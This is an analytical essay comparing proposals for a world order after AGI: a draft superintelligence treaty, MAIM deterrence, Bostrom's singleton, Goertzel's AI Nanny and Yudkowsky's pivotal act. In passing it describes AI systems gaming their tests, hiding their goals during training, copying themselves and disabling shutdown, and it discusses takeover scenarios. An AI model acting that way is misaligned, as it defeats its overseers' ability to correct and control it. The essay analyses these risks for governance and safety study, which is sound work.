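# What a world order after AGI must prevent: the published proposals compared

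## What a stabilizing order is and how its prohibitions can be compared

A stabilizing order is a lasting arrangement that prevents catastrophe once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can. The order might be an agency, a treaty, a balance of power or a set of defences. Philosophers, AI researchers and security analysts have proposed several such orders over the past two decades, and each implies a list of prohibitions, the things the order must stop. The difficulty is deciding which events belong on the list if the order is to leave everything else for people to choose. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, described one extreme, a superintelligent machine that people would barely notice and that does little beyond enforcing a few background conditions such as security.

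Societies usually deal with new dangers by trial and error. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, gives the main reason to doubt that this will keep working. AI that can do research might produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and new weapons and ways of seizing power would then arrive faster than institutions could learn to handle them. Trial and error also requires mistakes that a society can survive and undo, so the natural candidates for the list are events that would leave no chance to try again.

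### The basic terms

A fair picture of AGI is one system that could keep a company's accounts, draft its contracts and plan its laboratory experiments as well as the staff do. Researchers disagree about exactly where to set the bar. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they score from 0 to 100% across ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and the long-term storage of new information. One educated adult lacks the specialist knowledge of a whole economy, so a system could score 100% and still fall short of "nearly all cognitive work". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in the first place. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a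 narrower objection that matters more here, arguing that the definition leaves open whether performing well in response to a prompt is enough. A system that answers any question poses different dangers from one that runs projects on its own, and rules for one may miss the other.

Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In a month, it might design a medicine or a weapon that no human team could design in a generation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) needed a definition that would work in a treaty, so they defined superintelligence by its danger, as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This captures their concern, but nobody could safely test whether a system meets the definition.

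Misalignment is a gap between the goals a system pursues and the goals its developers intended. For example, a company might reward a coding agent whenever its program passes the tests, and the agent might learn to edit the tests. In a weak system this wastes a few hours of work, but if the system can outwit its overseers, the same kind of gap could lead to an AI takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the model behaves well throughout training, and by the time anyone discovers its real goals, it has copied itself widely and compromised the means of shutting it down.

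An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of all Europeans, but Europe recovered, so it was not an existential catastrophe. An engineered pathogen that spread faster, resisted treatment and killed nearly everyone it infected could be one. A permanent AI takeover would also qualify, even if some humans survived.

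Lock-in is a decision or condition that later generations cannot in practice reverse. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order, but an army of robots built for total loyalty would remove that check. Lock-in could also happen without anyone intending harm, for example if two governments bound their automated militaries to a treaty that stayed in force after both came to regret it.

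A stabilizing order could itself be a case of lock-in, because any order strong enough to prevent every catastrophe on its list may also be strong enough to prevent its own repeal. Bostrom concedes that a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, might last forever, and that a bad one would ruin a whole civilization. This risk is the best argument for keeping the list short, even for readers who think the dangers on it are grave.

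### One aim, four wordings

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute aims above all to prevent anyone from building superintelligence before people know how to do it safely. It pursues that aim in four ways.

- **A forbidden outcome.** Article I commits each state not to develop superintelligence "by any means" and to prevent its development anywhere in its jurisdiction. The route makes no difference.
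- **A forbidden act.** Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computation. That is about a quarter of what went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025.
- **A positive duty.** Article V gives each state 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors, move it into a declared facility and open that facility to inspection.
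- **An incentive.** Only members of the treaty may own or operate the AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A country that stays out loses the hardware.

An order can also rest almost entirely on incentives. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a deterrence scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. Once the threat is credible, a bid is no longer worth making, so no rule against it is needed.

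These wordings have different weaknesses. A forbidden outcome names what people care about, but an inspector has nothing to check until it is too late. An inspector can check for a forbidden act, but the act is only a proxy for what the prohibition is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit the capabilities of AI systems directly, but they limit computation instead because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, accordingly treats a computation threshold as an initial filter for risky models.

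The proxy also becomes less accurate over time. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a training run at the legal limit would reach a capability that takes 81 (3^4) times as much computation today. Superintelligence could therefore arrive even if every laboratory obeyed the ban, which is why the draft also restricts research on algorithms. The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design* summarizes a scheme by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in which rules prescribing exact behaviour suit risks that are relatively stable and common to the regulated parties, but the risk from a training run of fixed size changes as algorithms improve.

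Duties have a different gap, because a state can fulfil a duty without achieving its purpose. The Paris Agreement requires states to pursue measures to meet their own climate targets. *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* explains that the International Court of Justice, in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, read this as an obligation to make best efforts, with no guarantee that the targets would be met. Similarly, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends defending against engineered pandemics by installing germ-killing far-ultraviolet lamps in public buildings, stockpiling protective equipment and building a network to track new pathogens. A government could fulfil a duty to do all of this and a pathogen could still get through.

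An incentive leaves the actor free to choose, so it protects only as long as the actor judges that complying is in its interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is sympathetic to deterrence but expects MAIM to slow AI progress rather than halt it for good. It also describes how the actor's judgment could change: if developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the result would be dangerously unstable.

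Whether something counts as an outcome or an act depends partly on which part of the causal chain is being considered. Building a superintelligence, for example, is an outcome of training runs and also an act that could lead to extinction. A workable test is whether the item describes a state of the world, whoever brings it about, or someone's conduct. The draft treaty connects the two through a legal presumption that any unauthorized development beyond its limits is an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

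It is therefore a mistake to compare proposals by counting what they forbid. The draft treaty would add at least four prohibitions to the count and MAIM only one, though all five serve much the same aim. A single prohibition can also give an enforcer an enormous mandate, meaning the full set of things it may and must do. For example, Bostrom wants a singleton to avert, among other outcomes, evolution towards a dystopia, and the suggested remedy is to deliberately reshape which traits and ways of life succeed in the population. A register of computer chips is a small intrusion by comparison, however many clauses it takes to write down.

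Two proposals can agree on the outcome while one demands an act that the other opposes. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "pivotal act" to mean an action that decisively improves the long-run outcome, usually by removing the danger from rival AGI projects. The essay *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* supports a decisive change in humanity's course but opposes having one person, institution or AI system bring about all of it. It argues that an institution preparing for such an act does harm by being that kind of institution, and that the harm might outweigh the benefit.

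### Six questions for every proposal

A fair comparison has to take the lists apart and put the same questions to each.

1. **Which outcomes does it forbid?** Extinction, permanent tyranny and suffering on a vast scale are separate answers, and an order built to prevent one may tolerate another.
2. **Which acts does it forbid?** Duties and incentives belong here too, under their own names.
3. **Whom does it bind?** A rule may address states, companies, individual researchers or AI systems themselves. MAIM restrains rival powers and leaves terrorists to a separate programme of export controls and security measures.
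4. **Who enforces it, and how?** The enforcer could be an inspectorate, a hostile intelligence service or a machine.
5. **When does the prohibition end?** It may end on a date, when some condition is met, or never. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions, among them a record of several years in which researchers have successfully solved alignment problems.
6. **Which catastrophe does it answer?** This asks for the threat model: an account of which catastrophe is likely, who or what would cause it, and how. Perfect alignment does nothing against a dictator whose AI obeys every command.

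The middle four draw on the study of institutions. In 1995 Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom devised a method for breaking any rule into its parts. *The Institutional Grammar* (Siddiki, Brady and Frantz, 2023) describes the method's current form. A full rule states whose action it governs, whether it requires, permits or forbids the action, what the action is, whom or what the action affects, under what conditions the rule applies, and what follows from a breach. Siddiki, Brady and Frantz give an example from water regulation: owners of existing wastewater plants shall submit a maintenance plan to the department within a year, unless they have an exemption, or the department will suspend their licence.

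The training ban in the draft treaty fits this pattern. Each state (the actor) must not conduct or permit (the action) training runs above the threshold (the object), except where the treaty's technical body grants an exemption (the condition), or else it faces sanctions and, in the extreme case, forcible disruption of the project (the consequence). "Humanity must not go extinct" does not fit, because the grammar requires at least an actor, an action and a context, and this sentence has no actor. It states a purpose, and somebody still has to write the rules. Several of the proposals for a world after AGI consist largely of such sentences, so blanks under the third and fourth questions will be common, and they are informative.

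The grammar describes what a rule requires, but not why anyone wanted it. The outermost questions, on outcomes and threat models, cover those reasons. They also help separate disagreements about values from disagreements about facts. Two authors may both want to prevent extinction but propose opposite rules, because one expects it to come from a misaligned AI and the other from a war over who controls the AI.

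### Before superintelligence and after it

The proposals also address different stages. Three concern the period leading up to superintelligence. The pivotal act is a single intervention made when the first developers have AGI and others are close behind. The draft treaty would stop progress before anyone creates an AGI that could automate AI research, and keep it stopped, possibly for decades. MAIM describes rivals who are still competing for the lead.

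Others mainly concern the time afterwards. Bostrom's singleton could last indefinitely. The philosopher Toby Ord's existential security is a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. The engineer Eric Drexler's paretotopian outcome, in which almost everyone is better off and almost no one worse off, relies on the abundance that advanced AI would make possible. Authors who give priority to preventing extreme suffering are concerned mainly with the far future. Two proposals cover both periods. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny" is a caretaker system that would delay superintelligence until people understood it better, and Forethought's inventory of challenges covers the years of fastest change and the settlements that come out of them.

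If these dates are left out, the lists seem to contradict one another more than they really do. The draft treaty forbids the machine that could serve as the enforcer in one version of Bostrom's singleton. But the ban is meant to lapse once the danger has passed, and one suggested condition for lifting it is a cautious, globally monitored AI project, so the singleton could in principle follow the treaty.

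As of December 2026, the best AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics. At the leading laboratories they write most of the code and do a growing share of the research. This matters for the draft treaty because Scher and colleagues warned that once AI can automate a substantial part of AI development, limits on training are no longer enough and governments must also control how people run existing models. Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2025 that the AI superpowers already faced the threat of sabotage by one another, but such a threat is not a binding commitment. No binding international order of the kind these authors propose exists.

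## The minimal singleton of Bostrom and Goertzel

The simplest way to enforce a prohibition everywhere is to have one authority that nobody can defy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a singleton, a term he borrowed from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. In his note, written in 2005 and published in 2006, the agency at the top of the world order can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

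The definition leaves the form of government open. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine would qualify. So could a moral code, for example one that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow such a code and can check on each other, holdouts do better by joining, and the code may spread until it coordinates the whole world. But a world government would not qualify if an independent space colony lay within reach of Earth. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off.

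Bostrom describes the most minimal version, a barely noticeable machine, as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions". He warns against assuming that it would behave like a large human bureaucracy, which tends to micromanage and to expand its own powers. Some singletons would behave that way and others might not. But a singleton is defined by the powers it holds, and this passage describes how it might use them. A machine that intervened once a century would still have the power to tax everyone and redraw every border.

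### Four failures of coordination

Bostrom lists four problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. The most familiar is the arms race. A state that distrusts its neighbour feels safer with more weapons whether or not the neighbour arms, so both arm, and both end up poorer and no safer. Arms races are costly even without a war. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom puts the world's spending on nuclear weapons at well over ten trillion dollars. A singleton would end the race because it would have no rival at the top to arm against.

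A race to colonize space would work in a similar way. If some settlers used a new star system's energy to live well while others put all of it into building more and faster ships, the shipbuilders would reach the next system first. After enough rounds, the frontier would belong to settlers who use none of their energy to live well. Bostrom relies here on a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson, which predicts that without a singleton the race would burn up the "cosmic commons", the matter and energy that nobody yet owns.

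The item on extreme inequality concerns a state, an elite or an individual who gains a decisive technological lead, for example by building superintelligence first, and uses it to harm everyone else or to seize an enormous share of the world's resources. Bostrom acknowledges that the winner might become a singleton, so the objection must be to how the winner gained and uses supreme power, not to supreme power as such. He suggests that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly, presumably because the parties would be bargaining before any of them had won.

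The remaining item is undesirable evolution. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines a society of uploads, human minds running on computers. An upload might rent modules to do its accounts, then to choose its words, then to manage its life. Uploads that insisted on doing these things themselves would be less efficient, and competitors would gradually displace them. The result could be a rich and busy civilization with nobody conscious left in it. In a milder version, the workers remain conscious, but the economy rewards only endless drudgery, and play, friendship and art disappear.

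Copying would make this happen quickly. If an upload population doubled every week, it would grow a millionfold in twenty weeks. Such exponential growth would eventually outpace the supply of resources, because even settlers spreading in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources at a rate that rises only with the square of time. Without limits on copying, average income would fall until minds could rarely afford to copy themselves, and minds with expensive hobbies would be at a disadvantage.

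Bostrom argues against trying to stop such minds from arising. Some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves, and preventing every harmful change in a growing, learning population might require a frozen society in which nobody may experiment. He would instead change the fitness function, meaning the conditions that determine which kinds of mind multiply. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidize minds that keep their capacity for enjoyment. It would have to do so everywhere, because a region that taxed its most productive minds would fall behind one that did not, and selection would resume between regions. This reason for a singleton holds only if evolution would take this course by default, and Bostrom acknowledges that nobody knows whether it would.

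Uncontrolled superintelligence is not on the list. The note treats superintelligence as a source of decisive advantage and a candidate for singleton. Bostrom knew of the danger, since the 2004 paper counts self-enhancing AI with badly chosen goals among the ways the human world might end. The list probably omits it because it covers failures of coordination, and a perfectly united world could still misjudge the goals of a machine it built. An order could prevent all four failures and still end in an AI takeover. An entry on the community site GreaterWrong explicitly raises the possibility that the singleton could itself be an unfriendly AI that destroys civilization on coming to power.

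By 2019 Bostrom had a different list of dangers, which left out space races and evolutionary drift. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers inventions that would make devastation extremely likely by default. It defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Such an invention might let individuals destroy cities easily, give powerful states strong reasons to strike first, tempt millions of people to do slight damage that adds up, or carry a hidden risk. The race to build superintelligence appears in an endnote, where the leading developer must either launch an unsafe AI or lose the lead to someone more reckless. The enforcement the paper describes is much more intrusive than a subtle background presence. To stop the rare individual whom no punishment deters, states might need to watch everyone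 all the time, which Bostrom illustrates with a compulsory necklace of cameras and microphones. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Stopping states would require an institution able to compel them, which could be a single dominant superpower. Bostrom confines these powers to acts that nearly everyone condemns and disputes that could end in devastation, and he does not say whether the protection would be worth the danger of oppression.

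### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposes a machine enforcer that would look after humanity for up to 200 years and then make way for a more intelligent AI. Until then, it would delay the Singularity, the futurists' term for runaway growth in machine intelligence. He describes the Nanny as only mildly superhuman but also places it as far above humans as humans are above apes, which probably makes it a superintelligence in the sense used here. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and would control a vast force of robots, as well as factories, buildings and self-driving cars.

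Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, the opening piece of a journal issue on the Singularity, describes Goertzel as wanting to constrain AI both internally, through its values, and externally. The Nanny would combine the two, because its own goals restrain it while it restrains every other AI. The 2011 essay gives it seven instructions:

| Instruction | Type | Whom it restrains or obliges |
|---|---|---|
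| Do not modify the preprogrammed goals | Prohibition | The Nanny |
| Do not rapidly modify its own general intelligence | Prohibition | The Nanny |
| Do nothing whose result a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance | Prohibition | The Nanny |
| Prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals | Prohibition | Everyone else |
| Help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common resources | Positive duty | The Nanny |
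| Stay open to thoughtful people's suggestions that it is misreading its goals | Positive duty | The Nanny |
| Hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | Positive duty with a time limit | The Nanny |

Only one of the seven instructions restricts people, but it is very broad, because everything else the Nanny has to achieve adds to what it must forbid. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) presents the Nanny as a protection against the destructive potential of AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, yet none of the instructions mentions a weapon or a plague. The Nanny would have to stop an engineered plague because it has a duty to help abolish involuntary death. By the same reasoning, it would have to stop a technology that made food or housing scarcer, even if that technology endangered nobody's survival.

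Goertzel bases his case for building a Nanny on four factual premises and one value judgement. He holds that nobody can halt technological progress, that destruction keeps getting cheaper and easier, that people will become less and less able to monitor it, and that a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably bring about a good Singularity. He also judges that a permanent or very long restraint on technology would be undesirable.

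The claim that a Nanny would be easier to build is the weakest of these. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, the AI-safety researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel partly answers this by arguing that the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals intact while it rewrites itself into something far more intelligent, which the Nanny would not do. But the Nanny would still need the right goals from the start, and he admits that specifying them is a tough problem without a perfect solution.

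His confidence also depends on the kind of AI. He expected the first AGI to have explicit goals that engineers could write down, and he conceded that a system copied from the brain and only partly understood by its designers might be much harder to turn into a Nanny. The leading AI systems of 2026 are closer to the harder case, because they are neural networks whose behaviour developers shape through training and cannot simply set with a list of goals.

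The time limit also has problems. The wording of the instruction, "within 200 years", seems to allow an early handover, but Goertzel accepts that if people learned to build a friendly superintelligence after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. If they had solved nothing by the deadline, he suggests launching the Nanny again, perhaps with a better condition for giving up control. It would make more sense to set a condition from the start, because a more intelligent AI would not become safe just because 200 years had passed. The 2012 paper also allows a version that prevents the Singularity forever, which would be hard to reconcile with the essay's opposition to permanent restraint.

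### Self-protection as a hidden prohibition

A singleton whose only aim is to remain in place would still have to forbid a good deal. Bostrom argues that, to be sure of lasting, it would need to have no outside competitors and to regulate its internal affairs so that no challenge to its constitution could arise. It could not let anyone raise an army or build an AI strong enough to resist it. It might also ban the most dangerous kinds of mind and use taxes to hold back others that could outgrow its control.

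Emigration is also a problem, because a distant colony could become a rival. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could postpone large-scale space settlement until it could guarantee its own stability. It could then send out only colonists with a built-in desire to obey its basic laws, and require them to pass that desire on to their descendants. A religious community that settled a remote moon under its own law would break these rules even if it threatened nobody's life.

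A singleton can protect itself without forbidding ordinary politics. A democratic singleton could let voters replace the government every few years, as long as the new government inherited the same supreme position. But it could not allow secession or a competing authority. GreaterWrong's entry describes a similar drawback, that a singleton removes the choice between ruling systems.

Bostrom nevertheless thinks a singleton could be "a rather minimalist structure". It would not have to prohibit novelty, because it could step in later if an experiment turned out badly. This is an advantage over a regime that bans everything it cannot predict. But waiting is safe only if the singleton notices trouble in time and is still strong enough to stop it. A permissive singleton would therefore need good surveillance and a lasting lead in power, even if it seldom used either. It would rarely interfere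 with people's lives, but its mandate would still cover anything that might one day threaten it.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replies that this applies to AIs competing with rough equals, whereas the Nanny would be smarter and more powerful than any human and would have the explicit goal of staying that way for 200 years. This may explain why the Nanny would not need to grab more power, but it also means that the Nanny could not let people catch up. Because it must not rapidly raise its own intelligence, it would have to limit everyone else's, including that of people who wanted to enhance their minds. Goertzel hopes that some copies of himself will eventually merge with vastly more powerful AI minds, but under his scheme they might have to wait until the Nanny retired.

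### When the singleton itself goes bad

Bostrom himself worries about a bad singleton because it would lack the outside checks that limit the damage a bad government can do in a world of many states. In a world of many states, competitors may overtake a bad government, other states may intervene, and some of its people may leave. Technology also filters in from abroad, and the example of happier societies can inspire reform or revolution. The 2019 paper adds that a captured world government might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way to live.

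Bostrom replies that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself. People could then move between regions and compare how each one lived, which would restore some of the lost protections, mainly those against stagnation and honest mistakes. Variety would protect least against an enforcer that wants to keep its power, because no region could overtake or depose the authority above them all. The reply also doesn't help if the singleton is bad from the start, since a tyrant has every reason to suppress variety.

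Safeguards on enforcement might help more. Bostrom suggests a surveillance system that works only with the permission of several independent parties and shows each official only the information needed for a decision. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and warns against relying too much on governance. If he is right, the protection is worth less and the same risk of tyranny is harder to justify.

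The problem is more concrete for Goertzel, because the Nanny's builders could secretly program it to obey them. He is hopeful because builders suspected of this would risk being captured and tortured for the password, and because an open, international and democratic project would make a secret override less likely. The threat of torture is a poor safeguard, since builders who already controlled the Nanny would have little to fear. Openness is more promising, but it would not help if the design contained an honest mistake. Goertzel answers only "Oops" to the objection that someone might discover a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

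Goertzel sees two ways to install a Nanny. The most powerful governments could cooperate more closely than they do today, or one party could switch it on without asking anyone else, which would be a pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force is risky while opposing powers can still fight back. The attempt could start the war the singleton was meant to prevent.

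## The pivotal act and the prevention of rival AGI projects

Goertzel would give his AI Nanny seven instructions and up to 200 years to carry them out. Yudkowsky's proposal looks far smaller, since he argues that whoever builds AGI first should use it to stop anyone else from building an AGI that kills everyone, and leave all larger questions until that danger has passed. The act would happen shortly before superintelligence becomes widespread, but the prohibition it enforces would have to last much longer.

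### A guarded definition

Yudkowsky's term "pivotal act" dates from about 2015, when it appeared on Arbital, a reference site. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it as an act that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The long timescale excludes events that are good but don't change humanity's prospects. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis don't count, because the alignment problem would remain.

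The page compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences. A black ace ruins the future, a red ace secures it, and the dealing continues until an ace turns up. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal, and neither would a card that slowed the dealing by 1% be pivotal.

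Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a "guarded" term because he expects people to have motives for stretching it. For example, an applicant for an AI safety grant might prefer to write about unemployed lorry drivers, because that paper is much easier to finish than one on controlling a machine smarter than its makers. The applicant could argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each step may be true, but unemployment would be only one of many influences on the outcome.

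Until November 2021 the page also counted disasters as pivotal, including the creation of a misaligned AI that takes over the universe. This was confusing because destroying the world looks much easier than saving it, so how hard a pivotal act would be depended on which kind was meant. The revised page uses "pivotal act" only for good events and calls the bad ones existential catastrophes.

Most people now use the term for a narrower kind of action. AISafety.info's *What are "pivotal acts"?* defines it as typically meaning the use of powerful AI, without anyone else's consent, to delay AI progress or limit who can build dangerous systems. People also apply the term more loosely. Raemon (2022), in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, complained that they were using it for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A reply under that post says a delay can qualify if someone has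 a plan for using the time. For example, a six-year delay would be enough if a second plan would secure a good future provided humanity survived for six years after AGI.

The original definition also covers acts that forbid nothing. In one of Arbital's examples, a limited AI uploads fifty researchers and runs their minds 10,000 times faster than normal. If their project were three months ahead of its nearest rival, they would have 2,500 years of working time before the rival caught up. They would still have to solve the alignment problem in that time, and might fail.

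### Why the mandate is so short

Yudkowsky explained his reasoning to the AI researcher Richard Ngo in a September 2021 conversation, published as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*. The reasoning has five steps.

1. Aligning a very capable AI is extremely hard, and a serious mistake kills everyone, so nobody can learn from it and try again.
2. Even if much else goes well, only a few actors will have AGI for somewhere between three months and two years.
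3. After that, too many actors will have code that would destroy the world if any of them raised its intelligence far enough. Restraint by the first few will no longer help.
4. Somebody must therefore use the first AGI to prevent this while there is still time. If people could do it without AGI, they could do it today.
5. The AI should attempt the least dangerous task that will work, because a more powerful AI is harder to align.

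The second step is a guess about how long the leaders would stay ahead. With twenty years, they could study their systems slowly and persuade governments to act, but if rivals caught up within a week, there might be no time to do anything.

Arbital's *Minimality principle* develops the fifth step. It judges the danger of a plan by the kind of thinking the AI must do, not by how risky the plan's physical actions look. For example, searching every field of knowledge for ways to reach a goal may be dangerous. A careful design would make such searches rare and require the operators to approve each one.

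This standard tends to favour physical interference with rivals over diplomacy, even though most people would consider interference the more extreme course. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he would rather have a superintelligence solve an engineering problem than write AI code or model human psychology in great detail. Persuading governments to cooperate would require that kind of detailed understanding of people.

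His usual example is "melt all GPUs", which means destroying the graphics processors that developers use to train AI. He does not propose to do this. He chose it because it requires roughly the right amount of power and is about as politically unacceptable as any act that would work, though aligning an AI to do it safely would be harder than necessary. He told Ngo that he had a more suitable act in mind, also unacceptable, but did not name it. He therefore makes clear what outcome he wants to prevent but says almost nothing about how to prevent it.

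The argument also depends on an AI with a limited task being easier to align than one that rules generally. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts an AI that carries out orders of limited scope with what Bostrom calls a Sovereign, which pursues long-term goals for the world on its own. A task AI can ask its users what they meant, needs only enough power for the job, and can stop when the job is done. Its designers also have less to specify. Specifying how to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other harm is hard, but probably easier than specifying everything that is good.

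Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute use a deliberately odd test of this ability, in which an AI must make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells and then do nothing more. According to AISafety.info, a technique that could reliably get an AI to do this without side effects might also make a pivotal act possible.

In a discussion below the Arbital page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that limiting an AI to short-term orders would add much safety. An AI that had to consult people on every longer-term decision would be at a great disadvantage. Christiano thought it could predict their answers instead, and that its errors would mostly be harmless because it would be unlikely to predict that its users wanted to die. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system might find a proposal that would kill people but that they would approve by mistake. However, he said only that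 the probability of a Sovereign being much harder to build was more than 50%, which leaves considerable doubt about a central premise.

A task AI may also be hard to keep limited. Yudkowsky notes in *Limited AGI* (2017) that more power and intelligence are useful for almost any goal, so designers would have to keep every part of the system from trying to acquire them. He told Ngo that developers cannot train a system to be very good at driving red cars without also making it able to drive blue ones. An AI able to disable every rival project would have many other abilities, and its safety would depend on how it used them.

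### Too weak to work or too strong to be safe

A pivotal act that needed only a weak AI would be much safer, but Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), which *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes at length, argues that no such act exists. If a system too weak to be dangerous could stop every rival, people could probably do so already. They cannot, because the rivals do not want to stop and are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. To overcome this resistance, an AI would have to do things its operators could not work out for themselves, and weakness alone would not make such an AI safe.

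Yudkowsky's example of an inadequate act is using GPT-4, which was then a future OpenAI model, to improve public debate by explaining things to people on Twitter. This might do some good, but it would not stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

The argument is plausible but does not rule out every exception. An AI might be far better than people in one narrow field and harmless in all others, and success in that field might be enough. Ngo suggested mathematics as such a field. Yudkowsky conceded that a shallow system might prove one theorem slightly beyond human reach. He said that if proving theorems could save the world, research on that approach would immediately become the top priority.

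AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. No catastrophe followed, which supports Ngo's view that AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without one. But nobody has found a theorem whose proof would stop a rival project. The leading systems are also general, able to write software and carry out long tasks, which fits Yudkowsky's warning that AI systems with one ability tend to have others.

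Ngo also proposed using AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky answered that this would be more dangerous than a simpler pivotal act, partly because the AI would have to write AI code. Leading laboratories now have AI write most of their code, so they are already doing what he hoped to avoid, though with less capable AI.

### The harm in planning it

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts much of Yudkowsky's argument. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects continue after the first safe one, one of them will probably cause that extinction. But he disagrees that the first developers should therefore use their AGI to shut down the others by force, a view he says at least a dozen people had seriously expressed to him.

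Critch argues that the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. The laboratory would need staff who were willing to invade other people's property. Other institutions would not want to work with it, and as the team grew, its members would start to distrust one another. People who left would take knowledge of the plan with them. Rivals would then fear for their equipment and even their physical safety, and would take more risks to finish first. If the laboratory got a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them, leaving little time to check whether the AI was deceiving them.

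Governments would have similar reasons to fear such a project. A state that learned of one might sabotage it, and MAIM relies on that threat.

Critch also argues that a company with a safe AGI does not have to use it against its rivals. On the way to AGI, the company will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation. Critch wants humanity to have ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet, but he does not want AI developers to plan to build them.

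Several readers thought that he had misjudged his opponents. One replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan", and that people who favour a pivotal act have considered governments and expect them to do nothing. Yudkowsky pointed out that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, although it is much easier to see why a plague is frightening than why an AI is.

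Critch and his critics are largely answering different questions. Critch gives good reasons to think that preparing for a pivotal act would make the race more dangerous, but he does not show that governments would act in time. His critics doubt that they would, with good reason, but this does not show that one laboratory could succeed. The choice depends on which failure is more likely, and neither side offers a careful estimate.

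Critch's sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, describes how many institutions might share the work. They would make the internet much more secure and install devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI. One company might design the devices and several states might install them in their own territory. Critch calls the result an "AI immune system". He admits it would require solving many coordination problems, but thinks it is safer than a single act because the change would come in pieces and would alarm fewer people.

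In a comment, Yudkowsky asked who would run these devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He suspected the answer was a world dictatorship, and said he talks about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening any adequate plan would be. Another reader asked what would happen if a device in the United States detected a rogue AI in China. A false alarm could then amount to an attack on a foreign power.

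These replies do not defeat Critch's main point, since a system that many states agreed to would probably provoke less fear than one a company imposed on them. They do show that sharing the work would not make enforcement mild. The institute where Yudkowsky works later drafted a treaty that would give this work to governments, which suggests that the two positions have moved closer.

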